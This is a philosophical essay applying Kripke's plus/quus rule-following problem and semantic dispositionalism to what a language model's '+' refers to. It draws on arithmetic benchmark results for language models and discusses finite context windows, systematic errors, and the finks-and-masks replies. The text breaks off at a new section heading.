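# Whether Dispositions in Idealised Conditions Can Fix What an AI System's Arithmetic Refers To

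## Addition, quaddition and what a symbol refers to

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "68 + 57", it will normally answer "125", which is correct if its "+" stands for addition. Philosophers call the relation between a symbol and what it stands for reference, and they disagree about what establishes it. One long-standing proposal is that a symbol's reference depends on how its users would respond with it, either as they are or in ideal conditions, where they never tire, run out of memory or make mistakes. The main challenge to this proposal comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, whose *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) uses this same sum. For a language model, the challenge is to say what makes its "+" refer to addition and not to some other function that agrees with addition on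 every sum the model has processed.

A function pairs inputs with outputs. Addition takes two numbers and yields a third, so one can treat it as a set of ordered triples. The set contains ⟨2, 2, 4⟩ and ⟨68, 57, 125⟩ but not ⟨68, 57, 5⟩, and it has infinitely many members, one for every pair of whole numbers. If "+" refers to addition, it refers to exactly this set, and a set that differs in a single triple is a different function.

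Whether 68 plus 57 is 125 is a different question from whether somebody's "+" stands for addition. Nobody in the debate doubts the arithmetic. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the two questions by distinguishing arithmetical correctness from metalinguistic correctness, which depends on what the user of the symbol means by it. In the programming language Python, for example, "+" adds two numbers but joins two pieces of quoted text end to end, so "68" + "57" yields "6857". This is not a mistake in arithmetic, because "+" does not stand for addition there. Whether "125" is the right response to a string of characters depends on what the symbol means, which arithmetic cannot settle.

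### Kripke's challenge

Kripke imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person works it out and says "125". A sceptic then suggests that the answer should have been "5", because in the past the person used "+" for a function that Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus", and writes as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50, and 56 quus 56 is 112, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The function is odd but well defined, because every pair of numbers has exactly one "quum", and a schoolchild could learn to compute it. Every sum the person has worked out so far is also a quum. If "+" meant quaddition all along, then the answer to "68 + 57" that fits the person's past usage is "5", not "125".

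The figure 57 is arbitrary. Any person or machine has handled only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always choose a larger number than any in those sums as the point where quaddition departs from addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the problem directly to language models, with the finite training data in place of the person's past sums. A model's training text will contain numbers far above 57, but the sceptic can choose a higher threshold.

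The sceptic can raise the same doubt about the procedure people learn for adding, even though a procedure, unlike a list of answers, covers new cases. Kripke considers one such procedure: to add x and y, count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count them all. But the person has applied the word "count" only finitely often, so perhaps it meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless the heap came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule that explains "count" will contain signs that the sceptic can question in the same way. To stop the regress, one would have to find a rule that has no deviant reading and explain why it has none. The same problem arises for a model that writes out its working column by column. Its "carry the 1" is more text, and a reading on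 which "carry" changes its meaning in columns further left than any in the training data fits the record as well as the usual reading does.

The sceptic allows that the person has a perfect memory and may cite any fact about their past behaviour or states of mind. A language model comes close to meeting this condition, since its developers can store every number in the network and rerun any computation it has performed. (Kripke has a separate argument, about machines, on whether those numbers settle the matter.) The sceptic even admits that his hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, and insists only that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

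Kripke then looks for a fact that makes "+" mean addition rather than quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates, among them past behaviour, instructions the person once gave herself, mental images, a distinctive feeling of meaning plus, and a basic state of meaning plus that consists in nothing else. On the sceptic's behalf, Kripke rejects them all, either because they fit quaddition equally well or because they leave it a mystery how a finite state could cover infinitely many cases. The sceptic has to begin with past meanings because he needs words with a present meaning to state his case, but if no fact fixed what "+" meant yesterday, none fixes it today. He concludes that "there can be no such thing as meaning anything by any word", which Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". Kripke offers the argument as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and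 constructs for Wittgenstein a response that accepts the conclusion and relies on agreement within a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorses neither the argument nor the response.

### A question about what the facts are

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the sceptic's problem is about what could make "+" mean addition, rather than how we know what it means, even though the sceptic keeps asking the person to justify an answer. Someone who doubts our knowledge of a subject holds that our limited powers cannot give us justified opinions about it. Kripke's story would be a poor way to raise that doubt, because it gives the person complete access to everything that might bear on the matter. If even that person cannot find what made "+" mean addition, the natural inference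 is that nothing did. On this reading the sceptic is a dramatic device, and we can state the problem without him by asking how anything can have conditions under which its use is correct.

Not everyone accepts this. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, which Verheggen introduces, Alexander Miller defends the standard reading and Hannah Ginsborg attacks it. Ginsborg thinks the argument needs the step about what the speaker knows. On her view, the problem arises when a speaker cannot know that her present answer conforms to her earlier use, since a speaker who does not know how to go on does not understand the sign. The dispute matters less for a model's "+" than for a human speaker's, because the question about the model comes from outside observers, who can have as much data as they like and want to know what would make one interpretation of the symbol true and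 another false.

The challenge also differs from the doubt about induction that goes back to David Hume. Someone who has watched a model get a million sums right may still wonder whether it will get the next one right. That doubt is about what will happen, and running the next sum would partly settle it. But even a perfect forecast of every answer the model would ever give would leave Kripke's question open, because it would not show whether "125" was the correct answer from a system whose "+" stood for addition or a mistake by one whose "+" stood for quaddition.

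Barman and colleagues draw the same distinction between Kripke and Hume, but they do not always keep to it. When they consider the suggestion that a model's dispositions could fix the rule, they ask how one knows that the disposition is for plus rather than quus, and why one should assume that data outside the training range will follow the same pattern as data inside it. Those are questions about evidence and prediction. The distinction matters for interpreting test results. If a model fails on very long sums, the failure shows something about what the model can do, but its "+" may still refer to addition, just as a child's may before the child has learned to carry.

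### The two demands on an answer

According to Kripke, a fact can answer the sceptic only if it makes it true that the speaker meant plus and not quus, and shows how the speaker is justified in saying "125".

*Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the demand for the right function the extensionality condition. The fact that determines what the symbol refers to must include the triple ⟨57, 68, 125⟩, exclude ⟨57, 68, 5⟩, and settle the right answer for every other pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever consider. Almost everyone accepts this condition, including both supporters and opponents of reductive accounts, which explain meaning without using meaning, reference, intention or correctness.

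The demand for justification has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, meaning something by a word creates obligations, so if I mean addition by "+", I *ought* to answer "125". Some philosophers take the demand to be about reasons, so that the fact about what a speaker means must guide her and be something she could cite in her defence. On the weak reading, the demand is only that a symbol with a meaning has correct and incorrect uses. Boghossian took the weak reading in 1989, when he wrote that the "normativity" of meaning was simply a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. His later essay *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* uses Kripke's own sum to show why "correct" does not by itself imply "ought". If I mean addition, "125" is the correct answer. I ought to give it if I want to tell the truth, but if I want to mislead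 my audience, I ought to say something else.

The strong reading is still disputed. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the inference from correctness to obligation "the simple argument". Its opponents say that "correct" here only sorts uses of a word into two kinds, such as true and false, which implies nothing about what anyone should do. They add that if "ought" implies "can", nobody can have a duty to apply "green" to every green thing in the universe. The same could be said of a duty to answer every sum. Daniel Whiting responds by replacing "ought" with "may", so that a word's meaning only permits its correct applications. Other defenders of normativity distinguish the property that makes a use correct, which might be plain truth, from correctness itself, which they take to involve a standard that the use meets. The entry,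 revised in December 2022, reports little consensus.

The weak reading is enough for the question of what a model's "+" refers to. An account fails if it cannot explain why "5" would be a wrong answer to "68 + 57", whether or not wrong answers also breach a duty. The weak reading also avoids the question of whether a language model can have duties.

### Semantic dispositionalism

If past use does not separate addition from quaddition, it is natural to look at what the speaker would have said. She had never been asked for 68 + 57, but she would have said "125" if asked. A thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, would break if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Semantic dispositionalism is the view that what a symbol refers to is fixed by how its users are disposed to use it. In the simple form that Kripke considers,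 to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum in reply to any question "x + y", and to mean quaddition is to be disposed to give the quum. This account answers the original sceptic, because anyone who would have said "125" did not mean quaddition, at least not the version that differs from addition from 57 onwards.

The view appeals to naturalists, who hold that facts about meaning must ultimately rest on the kinds of facts the natural sciences describe. One can state what a system would output for a given input without mentioning meaning or intention, so the view could explain reference in terms of something else. Whether it works matters a great deal because Kripke's target, as Boghossian notes, includes two of the most popular approaches in the philosophy of mind and language: theories on which a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning, and theories on which it comes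 from causal links with things in the world. The view is also attractive for AI systems because researchers can run the same trained model on millions of sums and record its outputs.

Kripke raises three objections:

- The finitude problem is that a finite system's dispositions cover only part of addition.
- The error problem is that people have dispositions to make mistakes, which the simple account must count as correct.
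- The normativity problem is that a disposition concerns what a speaker *will* say, whereas meaning concerns what she *should* say.

Kripke gave the normativity problem the most weight and thought that almost all the other objections reduced to it. He wrote that the relation between meaning and future action "is normative, not descriptive", and no description of what somebody would do can set a standard for what she does.

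Boghossian opposes dispositionalism but thinks this objection goes too fast. He says it counts, at most, against defining meaning in terms of dispositions by analysing the concept. Meaning might still rest on natural facts, much as water is H₂O although nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "water". He also points out that every dispositional theory has to allow for mistakes, and so has to appeal to what the speaker would say in ideal conditions, in which her mechanisms could not go wrong. The ideal response then serves as a standard for the actual one. If a system would answer "125" in ideal conditions but in fact answers "115", the dispositionalist can call "115" an error. On the weak reading of the demand, this reply looks right to the extent that someone can say what the ideal conditions are without already assuming that "+" means addition. The normativity problem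 then adds little to the other two, and the dispositional account depends mainly on specifying those conditions.

### Why the question applies to AI systems

Kripke wrote about human speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* holds that they don't. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that they can refer, and draws on externalism, the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. It might seem necessary to settle this dispute, and perhaps also whether the model is conscious or has intentions, before asking what its "+" refers to.

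In a 1990 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian observes that Kripke's sceptical arguments rely on features of content and use no facts about the things that have it, so they apply to anything "said to possess content, whether it was mental or not". We can therefore ask what makes addition the function that a model's "+" refers to, if it refers to a function, without first settling whether it does.

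A discovery about the model's mind would not answer the sceptic either. If the model intended to add, the sceptic could still ask what gives that intention the content of adding rather than quadding. A reductive account also cannot appeal to intentions, since they are among the things it is meant to explain. Nor would it help if the model were conscious and had a special feeling whenever it processed a plus sign. Kripke considers such a feeling in the human case and finds that it does not single out addition.

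Kripke's argument concerns whether a sign has correct and incorrect uses. Calling this "rule-following" is strictly speaking a misnomer, and it causes some confusion. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that a machine can produce outputs that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you. That may be right in the everyday sense of the phrase. But Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that following a rule in that sense is an intentional act, which presupposes states with content and so cannot explain how content arises. To start applying dispositionalism to a language model, we need only a symbol that the model handles and the answers it would give.

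## What a language model is actually disposed to answer

When someone types "68 + 57 =" into a language model, a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a word or a few digits. The network then uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed during use. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

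The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If Q is the question and the answer A consists of the tokens T₁ to Tₙ, then

P(A | Q) = P(T₁ | Q) × P(T₂ | Q, T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | Q, T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and gives the three digits of "125" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. The probability of "125" is about 0.96. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model will answer "125" every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the model will answer something else about once in 25 attempts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

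These probabilities, with the rule that turns them into answers, are the model's dispositions. They cover even sums that nobody will ever ask it to do. They depend on the whole configuration, not just the weights, so the same weights may give a different answer if the prompt asks for written working, if the model can use a calculator, or if the temperature changes.

### The simple account and the size of the window

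On the simple dispositional account, a model's "+" refers to the function f if, for every pair of numbers x and y, the model is disposed to answer "x + y" with f(x, y). The account is most plausible under greedy decoding, because the model then gives only one answer to each question. The finitude problem arises because the account requires a disposition for every pair of numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs.

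A model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. Suppose the window is one million tokens and each token holds three digits, as GPT-5's tokens do (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). The window has to hold both addends and the answer. If each has n digits, together they take up about 3 × n/3 = n tokens, so each can have at most about a million digits. With one digit per token, the limit falls to about 333,000 digits. If the model also writes out its working at, say, 20 tokens per column, the limit is only about 48,000 digits, even with three digits per token.

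The model has no disposition to give a sum when the question is too long for its context window. The surrounding software may reject the input, or may cut off the beginning of the text so that the model answers a different question. Shorter notation helps with some large numbers, since "10^2,000,000" takes only a few tokens. But a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a window of one million tokens allow only about 10^5,300,000 different inputs, and there are infinitely many numbers, so most have no name that fits. Giving the model a calculator does not remove the limit, because a calculator's memory is also finite.

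The sceptic can now redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition whenever both numbers have at most a million digits, and gives 5 otherwise. Every answer the model is disposed to give fits both functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke made the same argument about human speakers, redefining quaddition to differ from addition only where the numbers are too large for the speaker to have any disposition to add them. Doubling the context window would rule out this version of quaddition but leave infinitely many others.

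Strictly applied, the simple account implies that the model's "+" refers to no function at all, because the model does not have a disposition for every pair. If the account is weakened to require a match only where the model has a disposition, "+" matches addition and infinitely many versions of quaddition equally well. The encyclopedia, following Boghossian, likewise says that a speaker's dispositions leave it indeterminate whether the speaker means plus or quus. People are in the same position as the model, since anyone would die long before reaching the end of a large enough number. The limit of these dispositions is more exact for a model, and its developer chooses where it lies.

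### The adder who drops carries

The error problem arises inside the window, with sums that the system does answer. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers "28". We want to say that she got it wrong, but on the simple account she got it right, because the function that matches her dispositions is addition without carrying, which gives 28 for 19 and 19. On that account, she would be making a mistake if she remembered to carry one day and answered "38".

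A dispositionalist could count only the answer that a person gives most often, which would exclude occasional slips. This does not help with Smith, who drops the carry every time, or with a model under greedy decoding, which repeats a wrong answer whenever it gets the same prompt, apart from small variations due to rounding in the hardware. Almost every error such a model makes is systematic in this sense, even if the errors follow no pattern that anyone could describe.

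Some errors in language models' arithmetic follow a pattern. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that language models writing a sum from left to right look only one column ahead for a carry. Take 147 + 255, which is 402. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so whether a 1 carries into the hundreds depends on the units, two columns away. A model that looks one column ahead cannot tell whether to begin with 3 or 4. If it regularly begins with 3, then on the simple account its "+" refers to a function that differs from addition for such sums, and the model computes that function perfectly.

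The simple account has stranger results when a model's answer depends on the order of the numbers. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, gave models 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, ten times each, and counted the pairs for which a model got A + B right but B + A wrong in at least five of the ten attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had 13,324 such pairs at a temperature of zero and 3,232 at a temperature of 0.7. Order doesn't affect a sum, so on the simple account this model's "+" does not refer to addition. Its reference would also depend on the temperature, so a user could change what "+" means by adjusting that setting.

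The simple account also makes it impossible to get better at adding. With written working, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 15% of sums of 15-digit numbers and none with 20 digits. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent directly edited the weights of this model and a smaller one, and afterwards they made no errors in 100 test problems at each length up to 30 digits. The natural description is that the models could not add long numbers before and now can. The simple account implies instead that their old answers were correct for the old meaning of "+", and that the edit replaced this meaning with another.

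### How well models add

Barman and colleagues trained small language models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested each model on numbers slightly longer than any in its training data. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
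|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

The two rows for Qwen3-0.6B differ only in that, for the second, the researchers added a code that marks which column each digit belongs to. The code contains no instruction for adding or carrying, yet it raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to a third. So how a model treats longer numbers depends on the design of the network as well as the examples in the training data. The theory of length generalisation tries to explain how the design affects this.

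In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave larger models a prompt with an exact procedure for addition. The procedure keeps track of four items: the two numbers, a carry and an output. Each step adds the last digits of both numbers and the carry, writes the last digit of the sum at the front of the output, updates the carry, and removes the last digits of both numbers. For 19 + 19, the first step gives 9 + 9 = 18, so the output is "8" and the carry is 1. The second gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the output is "38" and the procedure stops. The models had to write down all four items after every step, and then the final answer.

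Qwen3-32B, with its separate reasoning mode switched off, got 90 of 100 sums right with 5-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums at 5 digits came with a correct sequence of steps. In the other 66, the model wrote at least one wrong state or left something out, so it must have reached the total another way. A correct sum is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the prescribed steps. These results do not show that the model's "+" stands for something other than addition, since a pupil who already knows how to add might do much the same if a teacher insisted on an unfamiliar method.

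Yan and colleagues tested 12 models on numbers of up to 20 digits and drew a stronger conclusion, that the models match patterns and have no grasp of the rule. On ordinary digits the models scored between 73.8% and 99.8%. When the researchers replaced the ten digits with ten arbitrary symbols, scores fell sharply, from 99.81% to 7.51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98.92% to 16.14% for DeepSeek-V3. Including the rules of addition in the prompt also lowered scores. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying, which another model graded, fell from 74.49% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt.

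The symbol test shows that these models' skill depends on familiar digits. But it uses a new notation, and the question about reference concerns "+" in the familiar one. If someone adds fluently in ordinary numerals but gets lost in Roman ones, that doesn't show that she means something odd by "+".

Yan and colleagues also argue that a system that had fully mastered the procedure would be equally accurate at every length, like a calculator, while one that tired as people do would get steadily worse as the numbers got longer. Many models instead lost accuracy at 4 to 6 digits and recovered it at 8 to 10, which the researchers take as a sign of separate tricks for separate lengths. Qwen2.5-7B, the one model for which they list accuracy digit by digit, hardly shows the recovery. It scored 79.18% at 9 digits, 79.26% at 10 and 79.03% at 13, before falling to 51.5% at 19. Tokenisation can also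 make accuracy uneven. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, which is when its tokeniser can divide them into groups of three with no digits left over. A person reading digits printed in badly aligned groups would make uneven errors too.

Bie and colleagues, a team at Google, tested leading models of 2025, though not the strongest available in 2026, on adding two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits. They used 100 problems per length and asked for only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error explained 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In one, the model lined up the two numbers wrongly, as if one had been shifted sideways.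 In the other, it misjudged a close carry, carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10.

The close-carry errors look much like human slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a model that goes wrong at each close carry independently with probability p, so that it gets through n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 15 close carries, which is typical of numbers with 75 digits, that comes to about 74%. The pattern matched several models well, though not perfectly. A system like this carries correctly nearly every time, and its overall accuracy falls because long sums offer more chances to slip. (To sort the mistakes in this way, the researchers had to compare each answer with the true sum, so they were already taking "+" to mean addition.)

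By the autumn of 2026, language models could calculate with much longer numbers before making errors. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models 220 problems, consisting of sums with 10 to 1,000 digits and products with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three got every product right, and all their errors were on sums with 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted them without checking the arithmetic.

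Written working does not help every model. In the same comparison, the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 problems without it and 3 with it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B at three successive stages of its later training, on sums of 2, 4 and 6 digits. Only the final version gained significantly from written working, by 6.2 percentage points on the problems it finished both with and without it. Even that version sometimes went on writing without reaching an answer. The two earlier versions also did better when Dalton gave them the final version's working, so they could use good working but were less disposed to produce it.

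Tools remove most of the errors. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually wrote a short Python program to compute the sum. It still made some mistakes because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the result. With a tool, the disposition to answer correctly belongs to the model and the Python interpreter together, so a dispositionalist has to decide whether the interpreter's dispositions help to fix what the *model's* "+" refers to.

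Even a perfect score would not rule out a failure on some longer sum. Mohsenvand proves this for models that read their own earlier steps, as they do when they write out their working. The proof describes a family of networks in which, for any finite test, at least one network passes the test and fails later. Each network always looks up the right next step and scores it R above the alternatives, but also contains a component that raises the score of a wrong step. After n tokens of working, of which k are of a certain kind, this component adds 4Rk/(E + n) to the wrong step's score, where E is a constant. The wrong step wins only when that amount exceeds R, that is, when 4k is greater than E + n. Since k cannot be larger than n, setting E to 3M + 5 prevents any error in the first M tokens, but the network will still fail on a longer run if enough of the tokens are of the relevant kind.

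Such a network is a working quadder, with its threshold just beyond the last test. But the theorem concerns what tests can reveal. A network with the faulty component has different weights from one without it and would give different answers on long enough runs, so there is a fact that distinguishes them even if no finite test reveals it. Kripke's sceptic, however, can grant every fact about what a system would answer, including those no test has revealed, and still deny that any of them makes its "+" mean addition rather than a quaddition that departs from addition only beyond the window.

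### What a failure shows

A wrong answer is not enough to show that the model does not mean addition, because people also get long sums wrong. Few could add two 300-digit numbers by hand without a slip, and hardly anyone could do it in their head. If such failures showed that a person's "+" does not refer to addition, then nobody's "+" would refer to it.

Barman and colleagues argue more carefully, from how models fail. They say that a system that had learned the rule should extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as it reaches limits of memory and precision. People who learn to add at school do not suddenly fail at numbers one digit longer than any in their exercise books. Their models instead do well up to a certain length and then collapse, which Barman and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned regularities that hold only within the training data.

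A sudden collapse can have another cause, however. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave several leading models repetitive tasks, including addition without tools. If a model made errors independently at a constant rate β per step, its chance of completing N steps would be e^(−βN), which declines smoothly. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than that. It stayed high and then dropped steeply, at lengths between 7 and 344, far short of what would fill the context window. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with a formula in which the error rate itself grows with length:

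accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.05, accuracy is 98% for 10 steps, 58% for 50 and 2% for 80. With α at 1, which makes the errors independent, it would still be 92% for 80 steps. Other formulas fit the data about equally well, and it is not known why the error rate grows. But a system that does the same thing at every step, and becomes less reliable as the text gets longer, can evidently show a steep drop in accuracy. Hou and colleagues also divided long problems into parts and had the model solve them separately. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to half rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The task was multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics, so it is not yet known whether dividing long sums would have the same effect.

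This result and Bie and colleagues' finding that close-carry errors are roughly independent can both hold, because the two groups measured different things. Bie and colleagues recorded where the first close-carry error occurred in problems with exactly 15 close carries, whereas Hou and colleagues compared whole answers across lengths. Close-carry errors could be independent within a problem and still be more frequent in longer problems, and misaligned numbers add another kind of error.

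Accumulating errors cannot easily explain why the small models trained on short sums failed on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered 94.44% of sums with up to 15 digits, the longest in its training data, but only 0.10% of those with 16 or 17. Accumulating errors give no reason for the drop to come exactly there. Here Barman and colleagues have good evidence that what the model learned depends on the lengths it trained on.

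That evidence still does not support a conclusion about reference. With longer numbers, a model must read more digits as well as add them, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the two. A network trained without any 16th digits may be unable to tell which column one belongs to. The gain from marking the digit positions suggests that this was part of the problem. A person who cannot make out the digits on a page does not mean something else by "+" as a result.

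The failures also do not point to a rival function. If Llama-3.2-1B had answered "5" to every sum beyond 15 digits, one might suspect that its "+" stood for a version of quaddition. Its actual wrong answers varied, so they are not evidence for that. Barman and colleagues write that performance will collapse "as the plus/quus problem predicts", but Kripke's problem does not imply a collapse. A model whose "+" stood for a quaddition with a threshold of a million digits could pass every test in this literature.

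Nearly everyone is sure that Smith's "28" is a mistake, which is why her case counts against the simple account. A defender of that account could doubt that a model's wrong answers are mistakes and say that its "+" never referred to addition. This may sound reasonable for Llama-3.2-1B. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it would mean that "+" refers to a function that gives the sum almost everywhere anyone has looked, differs from it on a few scattered, very long numbers, and might differ from it elsewhere if the user changed the prompt. Nobody could say what this function is without running the model. Nearly everyone would instead say that the model adds and occasionally makes a mistake. To agree with them, a dispositionalist needs a standard other than the answers the model is actually disposed to give.

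## Extending dispositions to sums too large to compute

A dispositionalist who holds that "+" refers to addition needs dispositions that cover sums too large for the adder to compute. Kripke considers the most direct proposal, which is that a person would give the sum of any two numbers if her brain had enough extra matter to grasp them and she lived long enough, in good health, to finish the calculation. The matching claim about a language model is that it would give the sum if it had a large enough context window and enough time.

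Kripke answers that nobody knows what would happen to a person with such a brain. She might go insane, or start following a quus-like rule. He thinks such speculation "should be left to science writers and futurologists", and adds that the proposal seems right only because it presupposes what she intends. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, points out that our ignorance is not enough for Kripke's argument. If nobody knows what the enlarged brain would do, nobody is in a position to assert the proposal, but it could still be true, and scientists might one day discover that it is.

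Boghossian nevertheless thinks that the finitude problem threatens more views than Kripke's other objections do. Many philosophers have given up on analysing meaning in terms of dispositions but still hold that it supervenes on them, which means that two speakers cannot differ in what they mean without differing in some disposition. The error problem does not threaten this weaker view, but the finitude problem does, because even a complete list of a speaker's dispositions seems to leave open what she means by "+", in which case something else must determine it if anything does.

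### The glass on Alpha Centauri

Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), replied to Kripke that finite things have dispositions without limit. A fragile glass is disposed to break in "an infinite number of places and times". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass that would break if struck in the Alpha Centauri star system, even though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Blackburn thought a person's dispositions with small sums might similarly extend to sums she will never reach. The answer to a huge sum would be the one she would get by repeating her usual procedure often enough.

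Boghossian accepts that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions, but he thinks each case needs its own examination. The glass keeps the same structure on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could take in any number, however large, would need a different brain. In the encyclopedia's version, she would need one the size of the universe. That brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

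Boghossian uses a comparison with cars. A Volkswagen Golf cannot overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley when both are at top speed. It would be absurd to say that the Golf is disposed to overtake the Bentley on the grounds that it would if it had a Ferrari's power. We may ask what the Golf would do on a dry road with a full tank, since that varies the circumstances and keeps the car's powers fixed. Likewise, we may ask what a person would answer when sober, rested and in a quiet room.

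The encyclopedia also objects to Blackburn's mention of a procedure that the person uses, because using a procedure is already following a rule. The account may assume only that her answers to small sums conform to the rule for addition.

### Finks and masks

Another defence starts from the fact that a disposition does not always show itself when its stimulus occurs. Philosophers once commonly said that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin refuted this in 1994 with the example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is disposed to pass current to whatever touches it, but touching it removes the disposition. Philosophers call such a device a fink. In another example, from David Lewis, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and makes it unbreakable the moment something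 strikes it.

A mask, by contrast, blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. A glass with packing inside it may survive a fall, but it is still just as fragile.

John Heil and Martin applied these ideas to Kripke's problem in *Rules and Powers* (1998). They grant that a person asked to add two enormous numbers would not give the sum, but deny that she therefore lacks the disposition to give it. On their view, her mastery of addition is one disposition and her capacity to take in numbers is another, and only the second is finite. If she became able to take in larger numbers, her mastery of addition would need no supplement, because it is already "ready to go".

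Boghossian explains the idea with a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of instructions for the head. The table alone determines which function the machine computes. A machine with a short tape fails on long inputs, but it has the same table as a machine with an endless tape. Perhaps a person's brain likewise has one part that contains the rule for adding and another that holds the numbers.

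Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2008), object that the comparison with finks and masks fails. The sorcerer and the packing are outside the glass, but at least some of the factors that stop a person from adding enormous numbers are part of her and more or less permanent. If a steel bar's own structure keeps it from ever breaking when dropped, we say that the bar isn't fragile, rather than that its structure masks its fragility.

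Philosophers disagree about whether a fink or mask can be internal. Kittle (2015), in *Powers Opposed and Intrinsic Finks*, notes that Heil and Martin's account depends on this being possible, and discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who develops a condition that saps his strength only when he tries to use it. One might say that he is still strong at other times. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones.

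Language models provide a plausible example. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline any sum with more than 50 digits, but the model gets such sums right when a user persuades it to try. It seems natural to say that the habit of declining masks the skill, even though both are in the same weights. But here a different prompt brings out the skill, which is evidence that the model has it, and no prompt will do that for numbers that exceed the context window.

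Even if internal masks exist, Heil and Martin still have to show that the limits mask a disposition to add rather than a disposition to quadd. Boghossian makes this objection to the two-part picture. It is as hard to say which rule a part of the brain follows as to say what the whole person means by "+". The part that supposedly contains the rule is also finite, and after enough steps it will "sputter rather than give an answer".

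### What a disposition must rest on

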